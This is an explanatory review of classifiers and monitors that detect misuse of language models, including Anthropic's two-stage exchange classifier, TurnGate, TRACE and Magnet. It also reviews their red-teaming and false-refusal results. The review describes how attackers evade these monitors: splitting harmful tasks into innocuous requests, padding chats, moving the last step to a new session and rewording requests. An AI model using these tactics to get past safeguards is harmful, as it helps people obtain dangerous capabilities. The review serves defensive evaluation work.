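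The screen can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because each one only triggers a second check. But it must miss few attacks, because the ones it misses never reach the second classifier. If the screen passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 95% of those, the system's recall is about 93%.

The reduction in false refusals also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both mistake the same chemistry homework for a harmful request, the screen will pass on the exchanges that the classifier gets wrong, and all 1,000 false refusals will remain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. That is encouraging, but they measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, and the pattern may differ for legitimate users. They also found that the probe flagged harmless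 scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### The results on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system judges real requests without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system's final refusal rate was 0.05% of queries, or about one refusal for every 110 escalated exchanges.

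Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused. The two rates are nearly the same when attacks are rare.

Anthropic also presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is misleading. The 0.38% is an increase over Claude's own refusals, measured on a sample of conversations using a classifier with rules about chemical weapons only. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, with rules for all four kinds of weapon, and it refused 0.073% of queries in live traffic, so the drop on a comparable measure is about a third.

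| System | Computation (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

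Refusals fell by about half when the classifier began reading both sides of the exchange. Adding a smaller classifier in front made almost no further difference, and the final system refused somewhat more than either of the two earlier versions. So using two stages mainly saved money, although in theory it can also reduce false refusals.

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in computation compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. In the third system, for example, an updated large classifier used a third as much computation even without the smaller one in front. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

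The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the systems protected different Claude models and the refusal rates came from the first week of each deployment. But Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of the first two systems so that both refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The exchange classifier therefore didn't do better against attackers simply by being stricter. For a narrow set of harms within one conversation, a classifier can use more context and still refuse fewer people.

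The final system also held up well against attackers. In an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. One vulnerability is again too few to show much alone. But together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the older design's rate would have produced about 19. This is better evidence, though Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

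A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined people would find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system has a similar design, so it may also have universal jailbreaks, but the failure to find one in 1,736 hours suggests they are hard to find.

### Newer models and wider use

Figures from later in 2026 suggest that false refusals remained a problem when Anthropic deployed classifiers on more capable models. In June, Anthropic began rerouting flagged Claude Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* cites early Anthropic data indicating that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure.

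By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where many legitimate researchers also work. Anthropic separately gives some users access to models without these classifiers' output restrictions.

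Providers can retune a classifier without changing the model, so any published rate may soon be out of date. A classifier also catches nothing in traffic it doesn't cover, and red-teaming the classifier would not reveal such a gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

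In October, Anthropic described a further check that covers the whole conversation. After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involves potential harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed.

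These flags only mark conversations for investigation, while separate classifiers do the blocking, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. If each flag stopped an answer, a 1% false-positive rate would be hard to accept, because harmful conversations are probably rare enough that most flags would be wrong. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations to investigate them, so this check can leave a record even though the live probe doesn't need one.

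### Questions spread over separate conversations

An exchange classifier could in principle connect the robot builder's questions within one chat, but not across separate chats. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for tasks split over several harmless-looking turns, so their red-teaming doesn't show how often the classifier would catch such tasks even within one chat.

The red-teaming didn't test such projects either. Attackers had to get answers to a fixed list of harmful questions, and graders compared those answers with an unprotected model's. Some attackers in the 2025 exercise did split tasks into innocent-looking parts. Rewording a harmful question to sound harmless was also one of the two main tactics in the most successful reports, although Sharma and colleagues believe many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

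Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how much their classifiers might hinder a long project. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step project would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes the attacker has to ask a harmful question each time. If the attacker could instead assemble each step from harmless questions in separate chats, and this worked 95% of the time, the chance of completing all ten steps would be about 60%.

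## Monitors that follow one conversation step by step

When someone asks for all the pieces of a project in one chat, a monitor can reread the chat after each message and judge the requests together. It needs only the text of that chat, which the provider can discard afterwards. The hard part is choosing when to flag. Flagging at the first suspicious question will stop many people who only wanted that answer, but waiting too long will let the user collect all the pieces.

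### Judging the requests so far

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simple monitor of this kind. After each new request, a language model receives all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. This monitor never receives the main model's replies, but it does receive the output of tools if the main model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as web search or email.

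Their data set, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful tasks for agents that the researchers split into harmless-looking requests, with people checking the results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), who reused the data in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones in its section on agents. A harmful sequence has between three and thirteen requests, and its harmless partner is an ordinary task with a similar number of steps. Some pairs open with nearly the same request. Each harmful sequence has a mark at the request that makes the goal achievable, usually the last one. In DecomposedHarm's own scoring, a flag anywhere up to that mark counts as a success, so a monitor gets no extra credit for flagging the sequence earlier.

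Two later papers reran the monitor and got very different results. Pramod and colleagues turned the sequences into full transcripts, using Google's open model Gemma 4 to simulate both the agent and its tools, and tested nine versions of Chen and colleagues' prompt. With Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor, the simplest version flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts and no more than 10% of the harmless ones. Four versions with worked examples gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts, so no score cutoff could keep false alarms under 10%.

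In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor on conversations about chemistry and computer security, where harmless users share much of the attackers' vocabulary. With GPT-5.2, the monitor caught 59% of the harmful conversations and blocked 35% of the harmless ones. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it caught only 17% of the harmful conversations and blocked 10% of the harmless ones. The two papers used different models and tasks, so the harder harmless conversations may not explain the whole gap in false-positive rates. Still, a false-positive rate measured on ordinary multi-step tasks is a poor guide to how often the monitor will block chemists with legitimate questions.

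Rereading also takes more computation as a chat gets longer. If a chat has ten messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 2,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole chat each time processes 11,000. At 100 messages, the figures are 20,000 and about a million. A provider can offset this by using a small model. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a similar monitor running on a two-billion-parameter model still caught 88% of harmful transcripts within the 10% limit. Asking the monitor to reason step by step before it gives a score takes more computation because it then writes ten to a hundred times as much text.

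An attacker can also mix unrelated requests into the chat. Chen and colleagues found that this makes harmful sequences harder to recognise. When Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, recall fell by one to five percentage points for the monitors they ran on Gemma 4.

That small drop may understate the problem. The inserted requests lengthened the harmful transcripts to an average of 42 messages, compared with 28 for the harmless ones, and a monitor that scores every message has more chances to flag a longer transcript. Pramod and colleagues also left the harmless transcripts unchanged, so their false-positive rate doesn't cover the many users who move between several subjects in one chat.

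### Waiting for the answer that completes the task

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor can't reliably tell when to flag a conversation from the user's requests alone, because the danger depends on the model's replies. If building a robot were forbidden, for example, a user who asked about motors might get closer to building one from a parts list and a wiring diagram, but not from generalities. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the model's next answer together, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, and then passes or blocks the answer before the user receives it.

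TurnGate's target is the closure turn, the first answer that would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. If g is the goal and x_t is the conversation up to and including the answer at turn t, the closure turn is

t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

where Suff equals 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In a harmless conversation, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block.

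Shen and colleagues generated examples by having an automated attacker pursue harmful goals by asking GPT-5.2 innocent-looking questions. After each answer, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough information to achieve its goal, and the conversation ended once it did. The same program also held harmless conversations that started from questions with similar technical terms. This produced 8,000 conversations of each kind.

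They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the correct decision at each turn, then improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for blocking at the closure turn and for letting earlier answers through. They penalized it for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation, or blocking an attack too early. The penalty for early blocking could shrink as the block came closer to the closure turn.

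The table shows the percentage of held-out conversations with each outcome.

| Monitor | Harmless: blocked | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked earlier | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
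| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

Training on labels for individual turns clearly helped. A model trained only on labels for whole conversations blocked more than twice as many harmless conversations as TurnGate, which still blocked about one in six. The test conversations were deliberately difficult ones about chemistry and security, so the rate would be lower across ordinary traffic, but the legitimate users who have such conversations are the ones a provider has most reason to worry about blocking.

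The final stage of training also improved timing less than the drop in misses suggests. Misses fell by 20 percentage points, but early blocks rose by 13 points and blocks at the closure turn by only 7. Based on the scores Shen and colleagues report, TurnGate's early blocks came on average a little under halfway to the closure turn.

How often it blocked legitimate users also depended heavily on the subjects in its training data. A version trained and tested on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry conversations. When Shen and colleagues trained it on computer security instead, it blocked 26.1% of them. A provider would have to cover many more than two subjects, and users would keep bringing up new ones.

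Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker change its approach whenever TurnGate blocked it. The attacker achieved 26% of its goals with five attempts at each, and just under 68% with 25 attempts. Other defences did worse, but an attacker can keep trying against a monitor that starts afresh after every block.

A deeper problem with the definition is that whether information is sufficient depends on the goal, which TurnGate is not given. It has to infer from the text whether an answer would complete something harmful. The harmless conversations in the test share technical terms with the attacks, but Shen and colleagues did not build them as matched controls, so the results don't show how TurnGate would treat a legitimate user who needs the same capability as an attacker.

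### Weighing a harmless reading against a harmful one

Another way to avoid hasty flags is to make the model consider an innocent explanation first. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this before each answer, so it changes the main model rather than adding a separate monitor.

The model first lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, choosing from eleven types that include splitting up a task, narrowing gradually towards a forbidden subject, and claiming authority. It then writes the strongest case that the user means well and the strongest case that the user is manipulating it, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. From these it assigns an overall risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at a score of 1 or 2, gives a cautious and limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

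By comparing a harmful explanation of the user's questions with an innocent one, the model can treat a sensitive subject as innocent. For example, someone who asks how old locks fail may be a burglar or a museum conservator. If the model rated only the burglar explanation, every question about locks would push it towards refusal. When it rates both, earlier questions about restoring an eighteenth-century door can count in the user's favour.

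Miah and colleagues ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack against TRACE. On average, the attacks succeeded on 14.5% of harmful tasks, compared with 74.9% for the original Llama and 31.4% for STAIR, the best of the earlier defences they tested. STAIR also refused many harmless prompts, fully answering only 62.0% of those in XSTest and 44.1% of those in PHTest, a larger set. TRACE fully answered 93.6% and 93.0%, about the same as the original model.

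The average of these two rates, 93.3%, is impressive, but both tests use single prompts, so they can't show whether TRACE misclassifies an innocent conversation that gradually becomes more specific. Miah and colleagues report that the model almost never detected signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn chats, while in attacks the share of turns with at least one sign rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh. A more informative test of the effect on legitimate users would use long, harmless chats about sensitive subjects.

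Some of the signs could also count against honest professionals. TRACE treats a professional or academic framing as a possible attempt to get around safeguards. Zheng and colleagues' simulated users and some of Campbell and colleagues' students gave professional or academic explanations. The innocent reading may outweigh the sign in such cases, but single prompts without an explanation can't test whether it does.

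In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained Llama 3.1 8B to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before answering, but the result was much worse for legitimate users. In the version that needs no outside judge during training, the share of safe answers on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. But false refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB, a harder set of harmless prompts.

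The choice of harmless training examples probably explains some of the difference. Ma and colleagues used general conversations from a public collection, so the model could learn to refuse sensitive subjects without being penalised for it. In the second stage of training, Miah and colleagues added 600 conversations that approach a sensitive subject but remain harmless. During that stage, the share of PHTest prompts that the model fully answered rose from 85.8% to 93.0%, but XSTest scores did not improve. The two projects also used different attacks and rewards, which may have contributed to the difference.

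### When a flag counts as on time

Attack success rates and refusal rates don't measure when a monitor raises a flag. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark to measure this, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some contain decomposition attacks, with and without unrelated requests mixed in. Others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, including the reruns of Chen and colleagues' prompts.

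They first used two conventional measures. AUC measures how reliably a monitor scores harmful transcripts above harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts the monitor flags, here with the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones. On decomposition attacks, the better monitors reached an AUC of about 0.95 and a recall of 93% to 96%.

Under the third measure, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within a harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent takes the step that accomplishes the user's goal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that surprise parties were forbidden and a user got an agent to organise one through separate requests.

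| Message | What the agent does | Credit for a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Looks up restaurants | 0 (early) |
| 6 | Drafts an invitation without sending it | 0 (early) |
| 10 | Announces that it will email the invitation to the guests | 1 (window opens) |
| 14 | Orders a cake | 1 |
| 18 | Announces that it will text the guest of honour a false reason to come | 1 |
| 19 | Sends the text | 1 (window closes) |
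| 20 | Reports that everything is ready | 0 (late) |

The draft at message 6 doesn't open the window because an unsent invitation has no effect on anyone. Pramod and colleagues treat drafts the same way and also exclude research in public sources.

Suppose a monitor scores this conversation 6 out of 10 at message 2, 7 at message 6 and 9 at message 10. With a threshold of 6 it flags the restaurant search, and with a threshold of 9 it flags the plan to send invitations. Both flags count as catches when measuring recall, but only the second counts as well timed. The higher threshold would also make the monitor miss attacks whose scores never reach 9.

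The results with Gemma 4 as the monitor show how much the conventional measures hide. The last two columns of the table give the best result each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Flagged at any point | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| All requests and tool results, for a harmful goal (Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt) | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
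| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for whether the agent's latest action is harmful | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model call picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the flags outside the window were early. The monitor with the highest AUC and recall was among the worst at timing, and a monitor that read only the current message timed its flags about twice as well. Across all prompts, the best result was 50% on Gemma 4 and 54% on Qwen3.6. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, did no better, reaching 49% on the transcripts without added requests.

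These figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues picked each threshold on the same transcripts they used to measure the result. When they set thresholds on separate transcripts, the share of flags in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The measure can also be harsh, because the window can open only at one of the agent's messages. A monitor that flags the user's request immediately before that message gets no credit. Many of the early flags from the monitor with an AUC of 0.960 were on such requests, and giving credit for them made its timing about as good as that of the monitor judging actions. The timing of Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt did not improve in the same way, because its flags came even earlier. The start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it for each transcript, and when GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the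 transcripts, the two models picked the same message in only 27.

### What early flags cost legitimate users

Many people may start with the same requests as an attacker and then ask for different things. Suppose 1,000 legitimate users and one attacker all make the same first four requests, and only ten of the legitimate users also make the attacker's fifth. A monitor that flags the fourth request flags 1,001 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If it flags only the fifth request, it flags eleven people and still catches the attacker.

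A test can't detect this problem unless its harmless conversations resemble the harmful ones for several steps. If the two diverge at the second request, a monitor can flag at the third and still have a low false-positive rate. Flags come early in the Oxford benchmark, so its false-positive rates may not hold for users whose legitimate work resembles the start of an attack.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks three academic questions about the sociology of drug trafficking. Chen and colleagues' monitor blocked the conversation at the second question, and two others blocked it, one at the first question and one at the third. With any of these three monitors, a student asking these questions would have lost the conversation because of its subject. TurnGate let all three questions through. Shen and colleagues chose the example to illustrate TurnGate's strengths, so it doesn't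 show how often monitors wrongly block such conversations.

The prompt-injection transcripts give broader evidence that monitors react to alarming text regardless of what happens next. In the harmless versions, the user has an ordinary task, and the agent comes across a malicious instruction in an email and ignores it. The monitor that judged the whole conversation for harmful intent had an AUC of 0.52 on these transcripts, barely better than guessing, and could not flag fewer than 63% of the harmless ones. When the monitor judged the agent's latest action instead, its AUC was 0.985.

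Some early flags are not reactions to a topic, though. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags on decomposition attacks and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, but only one came before any harmful content. An unsent phishing email is a good reason for suspicion but may not be enough to end the conversation, since people who train staff to recognise phishing also write such emails.

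The right moment to flag a conversation depends partly on what the provider does with the flag. An early flag does the user little harm if it only marks the conversation for closer monitoring. If the flag goes straight to a human reviewer, the reviewer has to guess where the conversation was going.

The benchmark's 10% limit is also far too loose for automatic action, because harmful conversations are probably rare. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because most of the monitors could not work at a much stricter limit. At 2%, five of the six results for their three main monitors on Gemma 4 cannot be obtained, because each of those monitors gave its highest score to more than 2% of harmless transcripts, and no threshold can separate transcripts with the same score.

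Even when a monitor flags at exactly the right turn, the attacker keeps the earlier answers. The answers before TurnGate's closure turn are by definition insufficient for the harmful task, but an attacker with a weaker model at home, like the one in Brown and colleagues' study, may be able to use that model to fill in the last piece. The attacker can also stop one question short and ask it in a new chat.

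## Monitors that keep a record of one user's sessions

A monitor that keeps a record for each account can still catch an attacker who asks all but the last question in one chat and the last in a new one. It can't process a user's entire history before each answer, so it needs a rule for what to keep. Legitimate users' records grow too, and someone who uses a chatbot at work every day may, within a year, ask about most of the things an attacker needs.

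### What separate questions are worth to an attacker

Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker with a weak model gains by asking a strong model a series of harmless-looking questions. Existing safety tests were a poor fit for this. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solves more than 90% of the tasks in a widely used test called HarmBench, so an attacker wouldn't need a strong model for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer, rather than refuse, over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and computer security, so an attacker would have almost no refusals to get around.

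Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a rewritten question only if several strong models without refusal training agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and a pair of weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1 question in 100 passed, leaving 50 about biology. A smaller set covers computer security.

In the attack, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to split up questions turns each one into up to 12 smaller questions for the strong model, then uses the answers to choose an option. When Qwen answered the smaller questions itself, it got about 28% to 33% of the original questions right, not much better than guessing among four options. With GPT-4o answering them, the score was 74%, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 46%. Splitting lowered the score on questions that the strong model didn't refuse when asked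 directly, so the gain doesn't come from working in smaller steps.

The gain also depends on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions without help. Help from GPT-5 didn't change that score, but help from Gemini 2.5 raised it by 12 points. As open models improve, a monitor on the strong model will prevent less harm but will wrongly flag legitimate users just as often.

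### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The simplest record holds a user's latest requests, as many as a classifier can read at once. An attacker can evade this monitor by sending harmless requests until the harmful ones drop out. Brown and colleagues instead keep the 30 requests that a trained version of Llama Guard scored as most harmful, however old they are. When the user sends a new request, a language model reads these 30 and labels the user as harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the system denies the user's later requests.

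This buffer was tested on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. Llama-3-70B had an AUC of 0.71 when it classified single requests and 0.86 when it classified users from the buffer. For the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

An AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic action against accounts. If the scores of harmful and legitimate users formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users would also flag about 40% of legitimate ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of legitimate users would reduce the share of harmful users caught to about 21%.

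Brown and colleagues also report that the buffer's precision at 90% recall was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. Precision stayed in that range even when only 1 in 4,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful, while the precision of a classifier judging single requests fell to almost zero. This stability may not reflect resistance to padding. Precision also hardly changed when they raised recall to 99%, and if about 15% of the simulated users were harmful, flagging everyone would have given much the same precision.

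The same results include "false-positive rates" of 81% to 88%, but each rate equals one minus the precision, so it is the share of flags that were wrong. The share of legitimate users who were flagged could be much lower.

This kind of buffer also becomes less fair as the record grows. Suppose 1% of a security teacher's requests look suspicious. After 400 requests, the buffer holds four suspicious requests and 26 that look harmless. After 3,000, or ten a day for ten months, it can hold only suspicious requests, 30 of them. The teacher's behavior hasn't changed, but the monitor no longer has the ordinary requests that would put the suspicious ones in context. The simulated histories stopped at 400 requests, so the test couldn't have shown this effect.

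A monitor that reads only selected messages can still raise fewer false flags than one that reads everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three monitors on streams of sessions with workplace AI agents. All three monitors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Some of the harmless streams were ordinary work, while others followed patterns that resembled attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request. Another model reworded the attacks so that fewer of their sessions looked suspicious when read alone.

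| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught (of 26) | Caught after rewording (of 26) | Ordinary streams flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless streams flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All sessions in full | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The monitor that read each session alone did worst on harmless streams, partly because a single flagged session flagged the whole stream. The 50 selected messages gave the best results on harmless streams and on reworded attacks. But with only 14 attack-like streams, three false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5% to 51%.

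### A checklist that only fills up

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) object to any rule that keeps only the most suspicious messages. A piece of an attack may look harmless until the user obtains a matching piece weeks later, and by then the monitor may have dropped the earlier one. Their system, Magnet, records which capabilities a user has obtained instead of keeping messages.

They first tested whether separate sessions help attackers. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making a simple incendiary weapon. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a scoring list. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps were in one message, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. These rates are averages over 1,080 runs. Splitting up the task made no meaningful difference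 for some models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Magnet starts from lists written by experts, each naming the capabilities that one kind of attack needs. After a session, a language model reads only the AI's outputs, without the user's requests, and marks each capability 1 if the outputs demonstrated it and 0 if they didn't. Magnet then merges the results of all the user's sessions with a logical OR, so a capability counts as obtained if any session has a 1 for it. If V is the merged record, v_j the result for session j and n the number of sessions,

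V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

Magnet flags the user when V contains a set fraction of the capabilities on any one list.

Suppose building an underwater robot were forbidden, and experts had listed five capabilities it requires. Magnet is set to flag anyone who has four of them.

| | Batteries | Motors | Sensors | Waterproofing | Remote control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
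| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Merged record | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 5 |

No session covers more than two capabilities, but the merged record has four, so Magnet flags the user after the third session. Asking about motors twice adds nothing to the record, and neither would a hundred sessions about cooking, so the attacker can't push evidence out by padding it.

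The record is also small, at 25 bytes per user for 200 capabilities, whereas a buffer has to keep the text of 30 or 50 messages. The verdict is easy to explain because Magnet can list the capabilities it found. But if the provider has discarded the sessions, neither a reviewer nor the user can check whether the language model marked them correctly.

### A year of ordinary work

Because the record never shrinks, a legitimate user can only move closer to a flag. Consider an engineer who services pumps and has 20 sessions a month with a chatbot. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of covering any given capability on the robot list, independently of the others. After n sessions, the chance that the record contains that capability is

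q = 1 − 0.99^n

and the chance that it contains at least four of the five is 5q^4(1 − q) + q^5.

| Time | Sessions | Chance of having a given capability | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 60 | 45% | 13% |
| 6 months | 120 | 70% | 53% |
| 12 months | 240 | 91% | 93% |

The engineer never planned to build a robot and may have asked about motors and waterproofing for different customers, months apart. The 1% figure is an assumption, but real engineers may well exceed it for capabilities close to their own work. A colleague who uses the chatbot twice a month would take ten years to reach the same risk.

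The same calculation applies to mistakes by the language model that marks the capabilities. If it wrongly marks each capability in 1% of sessions, a user who has never asked about any of them has the same 93% chance of being flagged within a year. A monitor that judges each session separately also makes such mistakes, but Magnet stores them permanently and combines them. A test with only a few sessions per user can't reveal either problem.

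### The comparison on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, modelled on Azarafrooz's approach, selected the 20 messages closest in meaning to descriptions of known attacks and judged those together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

They rank the monitors by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

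F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Magnet's recall was 75.0% and its F1 was 84.0%, so its precision must have been

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.84 × 0.75) / (1.5 − 0.84) ≈ 95.5%

Isak and Dressman describe the set as balanced. If that means 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios, their percentages correspond to the counts in the last two columns.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful scenarios caught | Benign scenarios flagged |
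|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Using more than one session clearly helped. Magnet's advantage over selected messages is much weaker. It caught five more attacks and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be luck.

Six false alarms in 168 benign scenarios give a false-positive rate of about 3.6%, although the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%. If 100 of a million users (1 in 10,000) were harmful, Magnet would flag 75 of them and about 35,700 legitimate users, so only about 1 flag in 480 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, Magnet could wrongly flag only about 1 legitimate user in 13,000.

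At that base rate, the monitor that judged sessions separately would have slightly better precision, about 1 correct flag in 400, because it flagged half as many benign scenarios. F1 on a balanced set doesn't show this because it weights false alarms and missed attacks about equally.

### Who counted as benign

The benign scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations in WildChat and from failed attack attempts. Neither source includes many people like the pump engineer.

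Most WildChat users ask for things like essays, code or role-play, so their records should contain few of the capabilities on an attack list. They are therefore an easy test of whether a monitor avoids flagging legitimate users.

Counting flags on failed attempts as false alarms is a stranger choice, because the people who made those attempts wanted to do harm and a provider would probably want to catch them. For example, an attempt that produced three of the eight items on the phishing list counts as a failure, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. Many other failed attempts ended in refusals and left little for Magnet to record, which makes it easy to avoid flagging them.

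The comparison lacks matched controls. A web developer may build login pages, write automatic emails and set up hosting for clients, and could fill much of the phishing list without deceiving anyone. Magnet reads only the AI's outputs, so if those were the same as in an attack, it would record the same capabilities. Its false-positive rate for such developers should therefore be close to its recall, about 75%.

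The labels may also favour Magnet, because both rely on nearly the same definition of harm. An attack is labelled successful when enough items from an expert's list appear in the outputs, and Magnet uses the same kind of test to flag users, though with a different language model.

Isak and Dressman also tested whether an attacker could hide by repeating messages. They copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times, so the copies could crowd other messages out of the 20 selected. Recall fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor with selected messages and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

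In theory, repetition shouldn't affect Magnet, since an OR keeps every capability it has already recorded. The drop must come from the language model that does the marking or from chance, as the test used only 100 attacks. Recall can vary a lot in a test this small. For example, the monitor with selected messages had a recall of 72.0% in the main comparison but 59% here before any copying.

### Stated intent or acquired capability

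The case for tracking capability is that an attacker can easily claim any purpose in a request. In the phishing runs, the requests described each step as ordinary work, such as moving a website to a new server. Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor relying on stated intent leaves an attacker only one obstacle, whereas the AI's outputs are much harder to fake because the attacker needs them to work.

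Magnet reads only the answers, so disguises such as calling a surprise party "the dentist appointment" could get past both it and Anthropic's older output classifier. Magnet can also miss attacks that experts haven't thought of and listed beforehand, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge.

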